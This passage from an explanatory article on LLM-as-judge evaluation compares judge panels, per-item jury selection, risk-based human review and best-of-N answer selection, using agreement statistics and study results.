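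With features included, the model showed that all six judges valued length and creativity less than Arena voters did, and valued bold text more. The result for length can be consistent with the experiments in which judges favoured padded answers, because a judge can like long answers and still like them less than voters do. The researchers did not change the length of any answers, so length may also stand in for something else that voters liked, such as extra detail.

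### What a panel of judges adds

A panel combines the verdicts of several judges, usually by majority vote. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 90% of the time. With five such judges, it is right 94% of the time.

Shared mistakes remove most of that gain. Suppose each of the three judges is still right 80% of the time, but all three are wrong on the same 15% of items because they share a misconception. If their other mistakes are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time, and adding judges with the same misconception cannot raise that above 85%.

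Some evidence suggests that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even when different companies developed them. Goel and colleagues found this pattern in the exam answers of 130 models, using a measure that, like kappa, subtracts the overlap expected by chance. This comparison used answers rather than verdicts, but a judge without a reference relies on much the same knowledge.

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, measured agreement among judges directly. Three people and five language models scored 1,182 chatbot answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The models were the open DeepSeek R1, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B, and the closed GPT-4 and Grok 4. The table shows the average correlation between pairs of raters.

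| Question | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the answer do the task? | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Is the language acceptable? | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Does it contain hallucinations? | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

On language and hallucinations, the judges agreed with each other about as much as people agreed with each other, but they agreed much less with people. A team that looked only at agreement among judges would miss this problem.

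Averaging the judges' scores still helped. The next table shows how closely the scores from panels of different sizes, and from a single person, correlate with the average score of two other people. Mukherjee and colleagues report angles, whose cosines are approximately the correlations shown here.

| Question | One judge | Five judges | Unlimited judges (projected) | One person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
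| Does the answer do the task? | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Is the language acceptable? | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Does it contain hallucinations? | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

Five judges together did better than one person at deciding whether an answer did its task, and almost as well on hallucinations. Most of the benefit comes from the first few judges. That finding is better supported than the projection the paper emphasises, that no panel would match a single person on the last two questions. The projection extends a curve based on only five judges, and for hallucinations the remaining gap is tiny.

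### Choosing judges for each item

A plain average gives a weak judge as much influence as a strong one. *Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents Jury-on-Demand, which chooses a different panel of judges for each item. For every available judge, a small statistical model learns from human labels to predict whether that judge's score will be close to a person's. It predicts this from features of the text such as length, complexity and topic. The system then picks the judges with the highest predicted reliability and weights their scores by that prediction.

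Six of the ten available judges were open: gpt-oss 20B and 120B, Gemma 3 27B, Phi-4-reasoning, Llama 3.2 3B and DeepSeek R1. One task tested faithfulness by having the judge grade whether a retrieved text supported an answer. The results are in Kendall's tau, the share of answer pairs that a judge puts in the same order as people minus the share it puts in the opposite order.

| Method | Kendall's tau |
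|---|---|
| Average of all ten judges | 0.58 |
| Best single judge, gpt-oss 120B | 0.63 |
| Fixed weights learned from human labels | 0.65 |
| Jury-on-Demand | 0.68 |

Averaging all ten judges was worse than using the best one alone. Fixed weights made up most of the difference between the plain average and Jury-on-Demand, and they are much simpler to set up. But Jury-on-Demand does not have to run every judge on every new item, and its best panels for this task had only three members.

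The training and test items came from the same datasets, so part of the gain may come from the system learning which judge suits which dataset. Only some of what it learned carried over in tests on subjects missing from its training. A team without several hundred labels from its own field would probably do better to pick one good judge.

### Deciding which verdicts people should check

Instead of trying to improve every verdict, a team can have people check the ones most likely to be wrong. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, rank a panel's verdicts by risk without using any gold labels. Their score combines three warning signs:

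- **Ambiguity.** The panel as a whole does not clearly favour either verdict.
- **Mismatch.** Individual judges are unsure, or their confidence differs from what the other judges' verdicts would predict.
- **Instability.** The judges' probabilities tend to change when the answers swap places or the rubric changes.

Each sign becomes a percentile, z, showing how unusual the item is compared with others. With all three available, the risk score is

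risk = 1 − [(1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)(1 − z₃)]^(1/3).

For example, an item at the 84th, 78th and 75th percentiles has a risk of 0.79. An extreme value on one sign can raise the score sharply. In one Arena comparison, all the judges wrongly chose the same answer, but the verdict was so sensitive to answer order that its risk was 0.97.

The table shows how often the majority verdict was wrong. The last column follows from the other two error rates.

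| Test | Judges | All items | Less risky half | Riskier half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 17, not named | 34% | 20% | 49% |
| HaluEval | 6, not named | 19% | 8% | 31% |
| LLMBar | 5 open | 37% | 24% | 50% |
| LLMEval² (answer preferences) | 5 open | 21% | 16% | 26% |

The results for Arena and HaluEval come from existing verdicts by unnamed judges, so they do not show what an open panel would achieve. The other two tests used a panel of only open models, ranging from OLMo 3 7B to a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. Those judges had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning, which probably made them less accurate on LLMBar's tempting wrong answers. The tests were also small, with 83 and 40 items in each evaluation.

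If reviewers made no mistakes, having them check the riskier half of the verdicts on HaluEval would reduce the error rate from 19% to about 4%, while checking a random half would reduce it to about 10%. Review would help less on Arena, because a reviewer may have different tastes from the visitor who voted.

Averaging the judges' probabilities and accepting the half furthest from 50% is simpler than using the full risk score and did almost as well on HaluEval, with 8.1% errors compared with 7.9%. The gap was larger on Arena, with 22.9% compared with 19.5%. Counting votes alone was worse on both tests, which is a good reason to use open judges whose probabilities are available.

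The risk score could also flag some errors when nearly all the judges agreed, but it does not protect against a mistake that every judge makes confidently. A team should therefore have people check a small random sample of the low-risk verdicts too, to estimate how many errors it is accepting.

### Picking the best of several answers

Some chatbots generate several answers to a question and show the user the one that a judge scores highest. This requires the judge to rank answers to the same question. A correlation calculated across all questions may not show whether the judge can do this, because some questions tend to get better answers than others, and a judge that recognises only those questions will still have a good overall correlation.

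Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested this on 5,000 Arena prompts with four answers each. The main judge was the closed GPT-5, and the reference scores came from an earlier evaluation. The study measures

recovery = (quality of chosen answers − average quality) / (quality of best answers − average quality).

If the average answer scores 0.60, the best one 0.80 and the judge's choice 0.64, recovery is 20%. Choosing at random gives 0%, and always choosing the best gives 100%.

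GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but at only 0.27 after removing differences between questions. Its recovery was 21%. About two thirds of the pairs of answers to the same question received identical scores, so the software often chose at random.

Landesberg also compared five judges on 500 of the prompts. The only open one, Llama 3.3 70B, recovered 19%, while the best, GPT-5.2, recovered 69%. The four answers to each prompt all came from large Llama models and were often similar in quality. Adding a deliberately bad answer raised GPT-5's recovery from 21% to 67%, even though it was no better at telling the good answers apart. A team should test its judge on answers as similar in quality as those the judge will have to choose between.

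Asking the judge to compare answers directly can help. In a test of 7,000 pairs, this reduced ties from 60% to 4% and raised recovery from 21% to 61%. However, 500 of those pairs included an obviously bad answer, and direct comparison did worse than scoring each answer separately in a stricter test with four answers and a fixed budget. Direct comparison is worth trying, but good results on pairs may not hold for larger sets.

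### Matching the judge to the use

| Use | What the judge has to do | Where human labels help most |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking chatbots | Be equally lenient towards each one | A random sample from every chatbot |
| Estimating an error rate | Have known error rates on that chatbot | A random sample from the same chatbot, renewed when its replies change |
| Picking the best answer | Rank answers to the same question | Several labelled answers per question |
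| Deciding single cases | Be right on each one | Review of risky verdicts, plus a random sample of the rest |

Ranking chatbots requires the least accuracy from the judge. If the judge is equally lenient towards all of them, a team can rank them by their raw flag rates, because applying the same correction to every chatbot does not change their order. With 1,000 replies from each of the two chatbots in the first example, the 6.5-point gap has a margin of error of less than 4 points.

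The same judge is much less reliable on single cases. If 100 of 1,000 replies are wrong, it flags 215, of which only 80 are wrong. Software that blocked every flagged reply would therefore block 135 good ones. If people read the flagged replies, they could catch 80% of the errors by reading about a fifth of the replies. The other 20 errors would be among the 785 unflagged replies. A company that cannot accept 20 missed errors, for instance because the replies give medical advice, would need a more sensitive judge or people to read the unflagged replies as well.
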